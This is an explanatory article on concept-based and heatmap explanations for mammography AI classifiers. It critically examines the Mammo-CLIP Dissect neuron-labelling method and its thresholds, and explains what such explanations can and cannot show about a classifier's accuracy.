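# Concept-based explanations of mammography AI: what they show clinicians about a model's reliability

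## What a mammography classifier reports and what a concept-based explanation adds

A concept-based explanation describes an image classifier in terms of properties that a person can name. In breast imaging, these are properties that radiologists already write in their reports, such as a mass, a spiculated margin, a group of calcifications or a dense breast. Some explanations describe what a classifier has learned in general, and others describe why it gave a particular image its score. Researchers make them because modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a classifier gave a score by looking at the parameters directly.

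Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast, and screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms to find cancers early. A standard examination consists of four images. Each breast gets a craniocaudal (CC) view, from above, and a mediolateral oblique (MLO) view, from the side. The radiologist reads them together, compares left with right, looks for change since earlier examinations, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The signs can be hard to see because calcifications can be tiny, some abnormalities never form a distinct object, and the evidence may lie in several places or across views (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*).

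A classifier takes one or more of these images and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. Depending on the system, the score applies to a cropped lesion, a single view, a breast or the whole examination, and accuracy figures for one do not apply to the others. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. From a score of 0.7 alone, the radiologist cannot tell whether a mass or a patch of calcifications produced it.

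### The terms radiologists use

Radiologists describe their findings using terms from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), published by the American College of Radiology (ACR). BI-RADS has been in use for 34 years, according to ACR's *BI-RADS* page. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the current vocabulary.

A mass is a three-dimensional lesion that bulges outward along at least part of its contour. Radiologists describe its shape (oval, lobulated, round or irregular) and its margin. A circumscribed margin stands out sharply from the surrounding tissue along at least 75% of its length. An obscured margin is hidden by neighbouring tissue along a quarter or more of its length. An indistinct margin has no clear edge, and a spiculated margin has lines radiating from the mass, a pattern common in invasive cancers.

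Calcifications are small calcium deposits. Many kinds are typically benign, such as the parallel tracks that follow a blood vessel. Suspicious kinds include fine pleomorphic calcifications, which vary in size and shape and are usually smaller than 0.5 mm, and fine linear ones, which sometimes branch. Their arrangement also matters, since a triangular patch with its tip toward the nipple suggests deposits in a duct and its branches. In architectural distortion, the breast tissue looks distorted but no definite mass is visible.

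Breast density describes how much of the breast is fibroglandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do. The grades run from A, almost entirely fatty, to D, extremely dense. At C the tissue may hide small masses, and at D it lowers the sensitivity of mammography. (The lexicon also grades the density of a mass, which is a different property with the same name.)

A BI-RADS report ends with an assessment category that corresponds to a likelihood of cancer. The likelihood is essentially 0% for categories 1 and 2, at most 2% for category 3, more than 2% but less than 95% for category 4, and at least 95% for category 5. Categories 4 and 5 lead to a biopsy. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, for instance because the woman needs more images.

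The vocabulary also changes between editions of the manual. ACR (2025) brought back "lobulated" as a shape and dropped "microlobulated" as a margin, so radiologists now record such a margin as "indistinct". A list of concepts drawn from the 2013 edition will therefore not quite match a report written today. Public image collections can use even older terms. CBIS-DDSM, a widely used set of digitised film mammograms, has density grades from a lexicon that predates the 2013 edition.

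### Accuracy in counts

One small table is enough to explain most of the accuracy measures. Its counts come from *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a test of IAIA-BL, which is a classifier of breast masses developed on images from Duke University. The researchers ran the model on test images from Duke and on images from Emory University and iCAD, a vendor of detection software. IAIA-BL classifies a crop around a mass that a radiologist has already marked, so the test doesn't measure screening performance. The researchers set one threshold, at which the model missed fewer than 20% of the Duke cancers, and used it for all three sets of images.

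| Test images | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Benign flagged | Benign not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke (78) | 30 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Emory (103) | 26 | 1 | 65 | 11 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags. It was 83% at Duke (30 of 36) and 96% at Emory (26 of 27). Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that the model leaves unflagged. It was 57% at Duke (24 of 42) and 14% at Emory (11 of 76). The model flagged 91 of the 103 images at Emory, and flagging nearly every image raises sensitivity, so the higher sensitivity there doesn't show that the model improved.

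Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be cancer, was 63% at Duke and 29% at Emory. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common cancer is among the people tested. If a test with the Duke sensitivity and specificity were used on 1,000 women, 10 of whom had cancer, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 424 of the 990 women without cancer. Its positive predictive value would then be about 2%.

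The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen cancer-free case, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect ranking. For malignancy, IAIA-BL's AUC was 0.84 at Duke and 0.74 at Emory, with overlapping confidence intervals. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.84 for Emory as well, but its comparison of the sites gives 0.74.)

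If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores near 0.8 are cancers. IAIA-BL's threshold in the table was 0.03, so a score of 0.05 counted as malignant, which is a reason not to read its scores as percentages. Of the 449 masses in the iCAD images, 447 were malignant, so a calibrated model's scores would have averaged close to 1, but IAIA-BL's averaged 0.51. The AUC cannot reveal this kind of fault because it depends only on the order of the scores.

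### Where and what

The most common explanation in radiology is the heatmap, or saliency map, according to *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (Pertuz et al., 2023). A heatmap is a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, the usual method, takes the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly the score responds to it, and adds them up. Occlusion, a more direct method, blurs a small window of the image, records how far the score falls, and repeats this at other positions.

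A heatmap marks the part of the image that influenced the classifier's score. When it marks a mass, a clinician still can't tell whether the mass's spiculated margin, its shape or just its brightness raised the score. In one example from Moffett and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted the whole lesion, and they judged that it gave no useful information. The maps are also coarse. In tests reported in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), a Grad-CAM cell covered about 6 mm of breast, more than ten times the width of a fine pleomorphic calcification.

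A concept-based explanation tries to show what image features a classifier responds to. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes a well-known method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The researcher collects images that show a concept, such as spiculated margins, and a control set that does not. The researcher runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate them by the activations they produce inside it. The direction that separates the two sets is the concept activation vector. The researcher then takes images of the class of interest, such as malignant cases, and calculates the fraction in which shifting the activations slightly in that direction raises the score for the class. Other methods assign radiological terms to individual neurons, the network units whose activation varies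 from image to image.

TCAV and Grad-CAM are post-hoc methods, which means they are applied to a network after it has been trained. Other models, such as IAIA-BL, have the explanation built in. IAIA-BL compares a mass with example masses it learned in training, scores the margin as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated according to the examples the mass most resembles, and computes malignancy from those scores with one fixed weight per margin type. Concept bottleneck models similarly predict named findings before the diagnosis. In both designs, the named quantities are steps in the calculation, but they can still be wrong.

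Explaining a model's behaviour requires running images through it, and these images are called the probe dataset. They need not be the images used to train the model or to measure its accuracy. For a heatmap, the probe dataset may be just the mammogram on the screen, while TCAV needs a collection of examples for every concept. Without images of architectural distortion, for example, TCAV cannot find a direction for it. Probe images can also contain incidental objects. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) describes over twenty thousand mammograms labelled for skin markers, implants, devices and compression structures, and concludes that such objects cause problems for mammography models. If an AUC comes from one hospital's images and the explanation from another's, they describe the model on different patients, so the AUC doesn't show whether the model's scores were right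 on the images used for the explanation.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect, and faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performed. A heatmap that highlights a scanner artefact may be faithful but implausible. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap is worse, because nobody can tell it from a good one by looking at it. The review for radiologists describes how Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random values. Several widely used heatmap methods still produced similar maps, which suggests that the maps depended mainly on edges and textures in the image and little on what the network had learned.

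Mammography researchers have begun to ask how such explanations should be evaluated. *Beyond the black box* (Ciardiello, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons in explainability from mammography AI, includes evaluation metrics among its topics. Pesapane and colleagues reviewed the published studies to see what each had measured.

Among 14 mammography studies, the review found six with built-in explanations, five with post-hoc heatmaps or similar maps, and three that ranked or characterised individual features. At least one of the built-in designs also produces a heatmap, so the count of five understates how common heatmaps are. The review also left out conference papers and most preprints, where much machine-learning work appears. It concludes that explanations that look plausible but are inconsistently validated still dominate the field. Five of the 14 studies offered only examples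 that looked right, seven measured the explanations on their own data, and two measured them on outside data.

Researchers can measure localisation, meaning how well the map coincides with a known lesion. Jaheen calls it a weak proxy for the quality of an explanation when used alone, since a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else. Localisation results are also modest. A common measure is the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of the map falls on the lesion. In a mammography benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues, cited by Pesapane and colleagues, this happened in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM and in 30% and 35% for two variants. Counting only the cancers that the classifier had caught changed these figures by at most one percentage point. So the classifier was often right while the map pointed somewhere else, and the pointing game doesn't show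 whether the map misrepresented the classifier or the classifier used something other than the lesion.

Jaheen separated these possibilities on 1,345 malignant views from CBIS-DDSM, with three networks and three heatmap methods. Grad-CAM's peak was on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of non-dense breasts and 44% of dense ones. To test faithfulness, Jaheen compared how far the score fell after removing the pixels a map marked as most important and after removing those it marked as least important. Removing the most important pixels lowered the score more in 94% to 99% of views. This is a weak test, and the maps passed it while often missing the lesion. Jaheen also filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the effect with filling in same-shaped patches elsewhere. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so part of the poorer localisation there probably comes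 from the networks rather than the heatmap methods. The different mix of lesions in dense breasts, chiefly more calcifications, accounted for about half or more of most of the gaps between dense and non-dense breasts. The work is a single-author preprint on one film collection, and every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found.

### Five claims

An explanation can invite five conclusions about a model, and each of them needs its own measurement:

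- the model is accurate on these patients;
- its internal features correlate with a concept;
- its prediction depends on that concept;
- the explanation looks right to a radiologist;
- the explanation improves the radiologist's decisions.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires its scores and confirmed outcomes, from biopsy or follow-up, for the patients in question. A sensible explanation is no substitute, as IAIA-BL shows. Moffett and colleagues measured how much of the model's strong activation lay inside the box that marked the mass. At Emory the figure was 1.00, the maximum. Yet the average AUC for naming the margin fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory. The model used the right part of the image and the right vocabulary, but it recognised indistinct margins, one of its three concepts, no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The data may explain some of this. Emory's boxes were looser, which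 raises the activation figure, and several radiologists had labelled the margins there, a task on which radiologists disagree moderately. The fall in the malignancy AUC is harder to attribute to labelling because those labels came from biopsies, though the samples are too small to be sure of its size.

Conversely, a classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons, and the clearest example comes from chest X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Chest drains are used to treat pneumothorax, so the network did best on patients who had already been diagnosed. The same problem could arise with mammography datasets. In CMMD, a public dataset, the prefix of the patient's identifier alone predicts malignancy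 with an AUC of 0.7753, according to *Label leakage through file headers* (2026). An image classifier does not receive the identifier, but if the sub-collections marked by these prefixes also differ in appearance, it could exploit the same pattern, which would inflate its accuracy on a test set from the same source.

To show that a feature correlates with a concept, a researcher labels the probe images for the concept and checks whether the feature separates them, preferably on held-out images. Showing that the model depends on the concept requires testing whether its output changes when the concept does. *DDxBasis* (2026), also outside mammography, found features that correlated with several nuisance variables, but the classifier relied on only one of those variables. Its tests on chest, skin and other images flagged five such internal features, which tracked variables such as the view position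 of a chest X-ray or the rotation of the film. The researchers then compared the classifier's AUC on cases where the variable pointed toward the right answer with its AUC on cases where it pointed away. The gap was 0.225 for view position, so the classifier did rely on it. For the other variables, the gap stayed below 0.05, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Film rotation had the largest gap of these, so they tested it further by filling in the black corners that a rotated film leaves. The gap did not shrink, so the classifier was not using the corners.

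Radiologists can judge whether an explanation looks right by rating it or by outlining the lesion for comparison. This measures plausibility. Most localisation scores also measure plausibility, because they compare the explanation map with a radiologist's outline without examining the model's computation.

Showing that an explanation improves radiologists' decisions requires a reader study, in which radiologists read similar cases with and without the explanation and the researchers know the true outcomes. The study must include cases the model gets wrong, because otherwise it cannot detect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is mistaken. Pesapane and colleagues searched five databases up to January 2026, and none of the 14 mammography studies they included had tested its explanations on readers.

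## Naming a network's neurons with radiology terms: Mammo-CLIP Dissect

One way to describe what a classifier has learned is to name each of its neurons. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski et al., 2025) does this for mammography networks. The method needs the network being explained (the target model), a probe dataset, a list of concepts, and a dissector, which is a second model that can compare an image with a phrase. Each neuron gets the phrase that best fits the images that activate it most. The target can be any vision network, and researchers in Norway have since tried the method on their own classifier.

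Mammo-CLIP Dissect's results are easy to read, but whether they predict which cancers a network will catch depends on how the method chooses names and when it counts a concept as learned. For example, a radiologist might learn that a network has neurons for calcifications and none for architectural distortion, and conclude that it will catch cancers that appear as calcifications and miss those that appear as distortion.

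### The dissector

The dissector is Mammo-CLIP (Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), a mammography version of CLIP, which is a general model that learned from pictures and their captions. Models of this kind have an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its own text more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. After training, the inner product of two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, measures how well an image and a phrase match. Mammo-CLIP's image encoder is EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, and its text encoder is BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text.

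Ghosh and colleagues trained Mammo-CLIP on more than 13,000 patient-report pairs from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, all in BI-RADS categories 0 to 2. The version that Salahuddin and colleagues use also learned from VinDr-Mammo, a public dataset of 20,000 images. VinDr-Mammo has annotations but no reports, so Ghosh and colleagues wrote templates that turn the annotations into sentences, such as "there is a suspicious mass in the lower inner right breast".

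Every name the method produces depends on this matching of images with text, and Mammo-CLIP isn't very good at it. *Mammo-CLIP* reports that the version trained on both datasets, when using only phrases to classify VinDr-Mammo images, had an AUC of 0.62 for calcifications and 0.76 for masses. When choosing among four phrases, one for each density grade, it was right 15% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A further drawback, listed in *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron names, is that the names come from a model that is itself hard to interpret.

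### From activations to a name

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, devised the procedure for everyday photographs, and Salahuddin and colleagues follow it closely. It has five steps.

1. The dissector computes an embedding for every probe image and every concept. The inner products fill a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept. A softmax function then turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1. The entry p(t|x) is the probability the dissector gives to concept t for image x when it has to choose among all the concepts on the list.
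2. The researchers run the same images through the target model. A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a whole map of activations for each image, and they average the map to get one number.
3. For each neuron, they rank the images by this number and keep the top Z. Salahuddin and colleagues use Z = 100 for VinDr-Mammo. Each of these images gets a weight w(x), the assumed probability that it really is an example of whatever the neuron responds to. In Oikarinen and Weng's version the weights fall evenly from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and all other images get 0.
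4. They calculate a score for every pair of neuron and concept, called soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI).
5. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

The score of concept t for neuron k is

SoftWPMI(t, k) = Σ log[1 + w(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)] − λ · log p(t)

where the sum runs over the probe images. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the first term multiplies together one factor per image. An image with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. An image with a weight near 1 contributes roughly p(t|x). The product is therefore large only if the dissector finds the concept in nearly all of the neuron's top images.

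The second term corrects for phrases that fit the images of every neuron. In it, p(t) is the average of the same product over all the neurons in the layer, and λ is a constant that Salahuddin and colleagues set to 1. A score above zero then means that the concept fits this neuron's images better than it fits those of the layer's neurons on average.

This example uses invented numbers to show the calculation for one neuron, six images, and the concepts "mass" and "calcification". Z is 3, and the weights fall faster than the real ones so that their effect is visible.

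| Image | Match with "mass" | Match with "calcification" | p(calcification) | Neuron's activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |

The softmax uses Oikarinen and Weng's scaling factor of 10, so for image 1 the probability of "calcification" is e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^1.0), or 0.90. With only two concepts, the probability of "mass" is 1 minus the probability of "calcification".

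For "calcification", the three weighted images contribute factors of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.65, and their product is 0.4969. For "mass", the factors are 0.19, 0.36 and 0.65, with a product of 0.0445. The layer averages need at least one other neuron, so suppose a second neuron's top images are 3, 4 and 5, in that order. Its products are 0.1084 for "calcification" and 0.3557 for "mass", which makes the averages 0.3026 and 0.2001. The first neuron then scores log(0.4969 / 0.3026) = 0.50 for "calcification" and log(0.0445 / 0.2001) = −1.50 for "mass", so it is labelled "calcification".

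Now suppose that images 1 to 3 also show a metal skin marker, and that the neuron responds to the marker. The activations are the same, so the ranking, the scores and the label are the same too. "Skin marker" isn't on the list, so the label has to be one of the two phrases that are. Oikarinen and Weng report real cases like this in photographs, such as a neuron labeled "zebra" that probably just detects stripes. The calculation also doesn't use the target model's cancer scores or the patients' confirmed outcomes, so a good classifier and a bad one can get the same labels.

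Oikarinen and Weng did check their labels, in two ways. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so its correct label is known. Given the 1,000 class names to choose from, their method found the exact name for 95% of these neurons when the probe images came from the same collection as the training data, and for 46% when they came from a different collection. Neurons deeper inside the network have no correct label to compare with, so crowdworkers judged how well each label fit the neuron's ten most activating images. They gave the method's labels an average of 3.57 out of 5 and randomly picked labels 2.61, which suggests that people are quite willing to see a fit.

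Salahuddin and colleagues do not report an equivalent of the first test, although they could have run one, because the correct name for the output of a suspicious-calcification classifier is known. They checked the labels of two neurons, discussed below, against the images.

### What it takes to count as learned

Salahuddin and colleagues worked with two radiologists to list 763 concepts. The 369 mammographic concepts come from BI-RADS, the VinDr-Mammo annotations and template sentences, and the radiologists. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, objects, colours and natural things. The researchers examined an early, a middle and a late layer.

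Every neuron gets a label, even if no concept fits it well, so the researchers needed a threshold. They averaged the scores of all neurons in a layer across all concepts, and counted a concept as encoded in that layer if its score was at or above this mean. In the toy example, the second neuron scores −1.03 for "calcification" and 0.58 for "mass". The mean of the four scores is −0.36, and both neurons' labels pass.

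Some label will always pass a threshold of this kind, because the highest of a set of scores can't be below their mean. The formula makes the threshold even more lenient, because with λ = 1 the mean score of a layer can't be above zero. This is because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average. A label can therefore pass even if it fits the neuron's images worse than it fits those of the average neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead set their cut-off at 0.16, the score above which human raters found the labels mostly right. Between 22% and 30% of the neurons in their two networks scored below that, and they called those neurons uninterpretable.

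The same arithmetic makes a high mean hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the mean rises when a layer's neurons become more alike in how they fit the concepts. If the two neurons in the toy example had the same top images in the same order, every score would be zero, and so would the mean, which is the highest value possible. Salahuddin and colleagues take a higher mean as a sign that a network's neurons align better with clinical concepts. The mean could rise in a network that has learned a great deal about mammograms, but it could also rise when the dissector gives nearly the same probabilities to every image.

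With the VinDr-Mammo test images as the probe dataset, Salahuddin and colleagues counted 298 concepts as learned by Mammo-CLIP's image encoder and 465 as not learned. The learned concepts included 240 of the 369 mammographic terms (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday words (15%). The higher rate for mammographic terms may come partly from the dissector, whose text encoder was trained on mammography reports. Running the method on a network with random parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heatmaps, would have separated this effect from what the image encoder had learned. The everyday words make up a fifth of the concepts counted as learned. A few colour words might suit a mammogram, but the rest are labels one would expect from a method that has to name every neuron.

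Every one of the 763 concepts passes the score threshold at some neuron, including those labeled "not learned." For any concept, at least one neuron in the layer fits it as well as the average neuron does or better, so that neuron's score is zero or higher, and the threshold can't exceed zero. If one passing score were enough, all 763 concepts would count as learned. The count of 298 only makes sense if a concept also has to be the top label of some neuron. An unlearned concept is then usually one that another phrase outscored at every neuron, which can easily happen to a phrase with many near-synonyms on the list. Salahuddin and colleagues noticed the overlap in wording and removed unlearned concepts that also appeared in a slightly different form among the learned ones. This cut the 129 unlearned mammographic concepts to 54.

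### Two networks with two dissectors

The main comparison in Mammo-CLIP Dissect is between Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on mammograms, and the same type of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. It tests whether the mammography network learns more mammographic concepts. The mammography network had the higher mean score in all three layers and more concepts above the threshold, both mammographic and everyday. Its strongest categories were consistently the radiological findings and their interpretation. Labels for the photograph network's last layer included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

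Training on mammograms probably made a difference, but this experiment can't show how much, because the two networks had different dissectors. The photograph network's dissector consisted of its own image encoder and BioClinicalBERT. Salahuddin and colleagues describe no joint training for this pair. In their account, later training on matched images and reports turned the pair into Mammo-CLIP. Without that step, nothing makes the embedding of the word "calcification" lie near the embedding of an image with calcifications, so the inner products mean very little. A label like "Shih-Tzu" may then be a coincidence, from which we can learn little about the network that received it.

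The mammography network has the opposite problem, since its dissector contains the network itself. The activations in the network's last layer feed into the image embeddings that the dissector compares with the phrases, so some agreement between neurons and phrases is built in. Worse, the neurons and embeddings can share a mistake. If the image encoder confuses skin markers with calcifications, its neurons will respond to markers and its embeddings will match markers with the word "calcification", so the wrong label would look well supported.

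The researchers' choice of threshold adds to the difficulty. When they compare two models, they use the higher of the two mean scores as the threshold for both, so the photograph network was held to a threshold set by the other network and its dissector. Using Mammo-CLIP as the dissector for both networks would have been a fairer test. In the paper's appendix, two networks do share a dissector (general CLIP, with photographs as probe images), and there the photograph network does better.

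The probe dataset isn't independent of the dissector either. Mammo-CLIP was trained on VinDr-Mammo, and Salahuddin and colleagues used VinDr-Mammo's test images to produce the labels. *Mammo-CLIP* uses the dataset's official training and test split but doesn't state that the test images were excluded from the first stage of training. Salahuddin and colleagues report 16,391 training and 4,095 test images, which is more than the dataset contains, perhaps because images with several findings appear more than once. It is therefore unclear from the two papers whether the dissector had been trained on the probe images. Even if it hadn't, it was trained on thousands of images from the same source, so its labels could be less dependable on another hospital's mammograms.

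### The implant neuron and the calcification neuron

Besides counting concepts, Salahuddin and colleagues examined two neurons in the last layer of the mammography network. For neuron 451, they used 84 images from EMBED, a dataset from Emory University, 42 with breast implants and 42 without. Four of the neuron's five highest-scoring concepts mentioned implants, and four of the five images that activated it most showed them. The researchers take this as a sign that single neurons can specialise in a clinical concept.

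The evidence from the images is thin. Half of the 84 images showed an implant, so a random draw of five would include four or more implant images about 18% of the time. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, many will do as well by chance. It would have been easy to report how well the neuron's activation separates the 42 implant images from the other 42, for instance as an AUC.

The labels draw on more than five images. Because the subset is so small, the researchers set Z to 84, so every neuron's top set was the whole subset and only the weights differed. The first few images still largely determine the label. If the researchers used Oikarinen and Weng's weights, a badly fitting image can divide the product by as much as 500 at the top of the ranking but by at most 33 at the bottom. The labels also depend on how the dissecting model represents an implant, and here that model is Mammo-CLIP,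 the same model whose neurons are being labelled.

One of the implant neuron's labels was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. Neuron 242, which the researchers examined with the VinDr-Mammo test images, also had labels that its images didn't support. Its five best concepts all contained the word "calcification", and its five most activating images all showed several calcifications. A radiologist found benign skin calcification, cluster calcification and benign calcification in the images, but not secretory calcification. "Stable calcification" can't be judged from a single image, because a radiologist calls a calcification stable after comparing it with an earlier examination.

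Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that the labels may sometimes reflect a keyword but not the words around it. The training sentences may explain this. For an image with a mass, the templates of Ghosh and colleagues combine "mass" with words such as "new", "obscured" or "spiculated". If they do so regardless of what the mass looks like, the text encoder can learn little from these images about the difference between a spiculated mass and an obscured one. The qualifying word often matters most to a clinician. For example, a skin calcification is harmless, but a fine linear branching one calls for a biopsy. At most, the label of neuron 242 supports the claim that the neuron tends to be active when there are calcifications in the image.

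Oikarinen and Weng found a related effect and considered it a strength of their method. Using probe images with no dogs, they identified the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons, which shows that a label can name something absent from the probe images. They could check these labels because each dog neuron belongs to a known class. A hidden neuron in a mammography network has no known class, so a label for an absent finding cannot be checked this way and may be wrong or correct only by luck.

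### What fine-tuning did to the labels

Mammo-CLIP's image encoder doesn't give a diagnosis, so it has no diagnostic accuracy that its 298 concepts could explain. Salahuddin and colleagues also turned the encoder into four classifiers by adding an output layer and training the whole network further on one task (fine-tuning). For three of the classifiers, they compared the number of task-related concepts before and after fine-tuning.

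| Task | Performance | Related concepts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Density grade | accuracy 0.860, F1 0.576 | slightly fewer |
| BI-RADS assessment | accuracy 0.795, F1 0.523 | no comparison |
| Mass present or not | AUC 0.874 | about the same |
| Suspicious calcification present or not | AUC 0.975 | more |

F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. When F1 is much lower than accuracy, as in the first two rows, a classifier often does well on common categories and badly on rare ones. The paper calls the second task "BI-RADS cancer classification", but VinDr-Mammo's labels for it are radiologists' assessment categories, so the accuracy of 0.795 measures how often the classifier agreed with a radiologist's judgement, not the share of cancers it found.

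The dissector's 0.62 for calcifications in general is far below the AUC of 0.975 for suspicious calcifications, though the tasks aren't identical. The images evidently contain the information needed, and a network that starts from Mammo-CLIP's image encoder can learn to use it. But Mammo-CLIP's own matching of images with phrases, which supplies the labels, barely picks it up.

The concept counts don't follow the classifiers' performance. Training on density left the network with slightly fewer density concepts in its middle and last layers, although it graded density with an accuracy of 0.860. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean a loss, because the researchers count distinct labels. If twenty neurons came to share the label "extremely dense", the count would fall even as the network became more sensitive to density.

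After fine-tuning, the calcification classifier had seven labels for the shape of calcifications in its last layer, up from four. Most of the new labels describe typically benign kinds, such as skin, eggshell and dystrophic calcifications. "Amorphous calcification", a suspicious kind, was a label in the original network but not in the fine-tuned one. A clinician who had only these labels might well think that the classifier had become worse at spotting suspicious calcifications, although it had been trained for that task and performed it with an AUC of 0.975.

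Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the shift may occur because benign calcifications are often larger and denser, and therefore easier to see, or that it may be another effect of the keyword. A third possibility is that a classifier has to recognise benign calcifications to avoid flagging them. The labels don't help to choose among these explanations, because none of the experiments changed a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the classifier's score.

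### The missing label for architectural distortion

Of the 54 mammographic concepts that remained on the unlearned list, 24, such as "radial folds", belong to ultrasound or MRI, and Salahuddin and colleagues consider it a good sign that the network did not learn them. Six of the 54 contain the word "architectural" or "distortion". Architectural distortion matters clinically, and they suspect that the network failed to learn it because it is subtle and may be rare in the training data.

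They may be right, but the label could be missing for other reasons. The dissector may be unable to match the phrase with the images, which is plausible given its performance on calcifications. The network may represent distortion through a combination of neurons, which the method could miss because it names neurons one at a time. Another phrase may also have outscored the distortion phrase at every neuron.

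Rarity in the probe dataset could have the same effect as rarity in training. The score uses each neuron's top 100 images, which is more than 2% of the VinDr-Mammo test set. If only a few dozen images show distortion, even a neuron that responds only to distortion will have a top 100 made up largely of other things. Oikarinen and Weng saw this in photographs. Their labels suited the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% had little to do with the label.

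Even if the network does lack an internal feature for architectural distortion, a classifier built on it could still flag many cancers with this sign, because the same breast may contain a mass or calcifications. A classifier that has such a feature could still miss these cancers if its output layer gives the feature little weight or its threshold is too high. A clinician therefore can't infer from the missing label how many cancers with architectural distortion a classifier will overlook.

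Mammo-CLIP Dissect does suggest which findings to test a classifier on. To test it on architectural distortion, someone would have to collect examinations in which a radiologist had recorded distortion and a biopsy had confirmed cancer, run the classifier on them at the threshold used in practice, and count how many it flags. If it flagged 24 of 30 such cancers, its sensitivity on them would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 63% to 90%, regardless of how its neurons were named. Running it on cancer-free examinations with distortion would give the specificity.

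## A Norwegian screening classifier explained without an accuracy check

Salahuddin and colleagues both named the neurons and measured the performance of their fine-tuned classifiers. Researchers at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo later applied Mammo-CLIP Dissect to their own cancer classifier, but did not measure the classifier's accuracy on the probe dataset. They acknowledge this in the study's abstract and stress that accuracy and interpretability belong together.

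The researchers first repeated the main results of Mammo-CLIP Dissect with Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, and again saw clinically meaningful concepts emerge across the layers. They then labelled the neurons of a ResNet101, a 101-layer convolutional network that the Center had developed in the AIforScreening project. This classifier aligned less well with the concepts than Mammo-CLIP did, and more of its labels were unrelated to mammography. The abstract doesn't give the size of either difference.

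The researchers attribute the difference to training, since Mammo-CLIP learned from images and text while the ResNet101 learned from images alone. They suggest that image-only models may give clinicians less interpretable explanations, but the abstract mentions no test with clinicians. The two networks also differ in architecture, training images and task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. Isolating it would require training the same network on the same images, once with reports and once without.

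When Salahuddin and colleagues fine-tuned Mammo-CLIP's image encoder on labels alone, its mean similarity to the concepts rose in all the layers they examined. This suggests that training a network to classify need not lower its alignment with the concepts, but it doesn't refute the Norwegian researchers' explanation, because the encoder had already learned from text.

### The Center's screening classifiers

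The Center develops its classifiers with the Cancer Registry of Norway, which runs BreastScreen Norway. The programme invites all women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Dahl, Holden and colleagues describe an early design with two ResNet101 networks in *A mammography classification model trained from image labels only*. The first network scores a whole image at reduced resolution. The software then finds the 1% of pixels that most affect this network's output, cuts out a square around their centre at higher resolution, and passes it to the second network. Each breast's score is the sum of the scores for its two views, and the examination's score is the higher of the two breasts' scores.

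*A two-stage mammography classification model using explainable-AI for ROI detection* (Dahl, Brautaset and colleagues, 2023) instead used a form of Grad-CAM to choose the square. The heatmap is therefore part of the classifier, because it determines the second network's input. The AUC was 0.974 for cancers found at screening and 0.931 when the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next.

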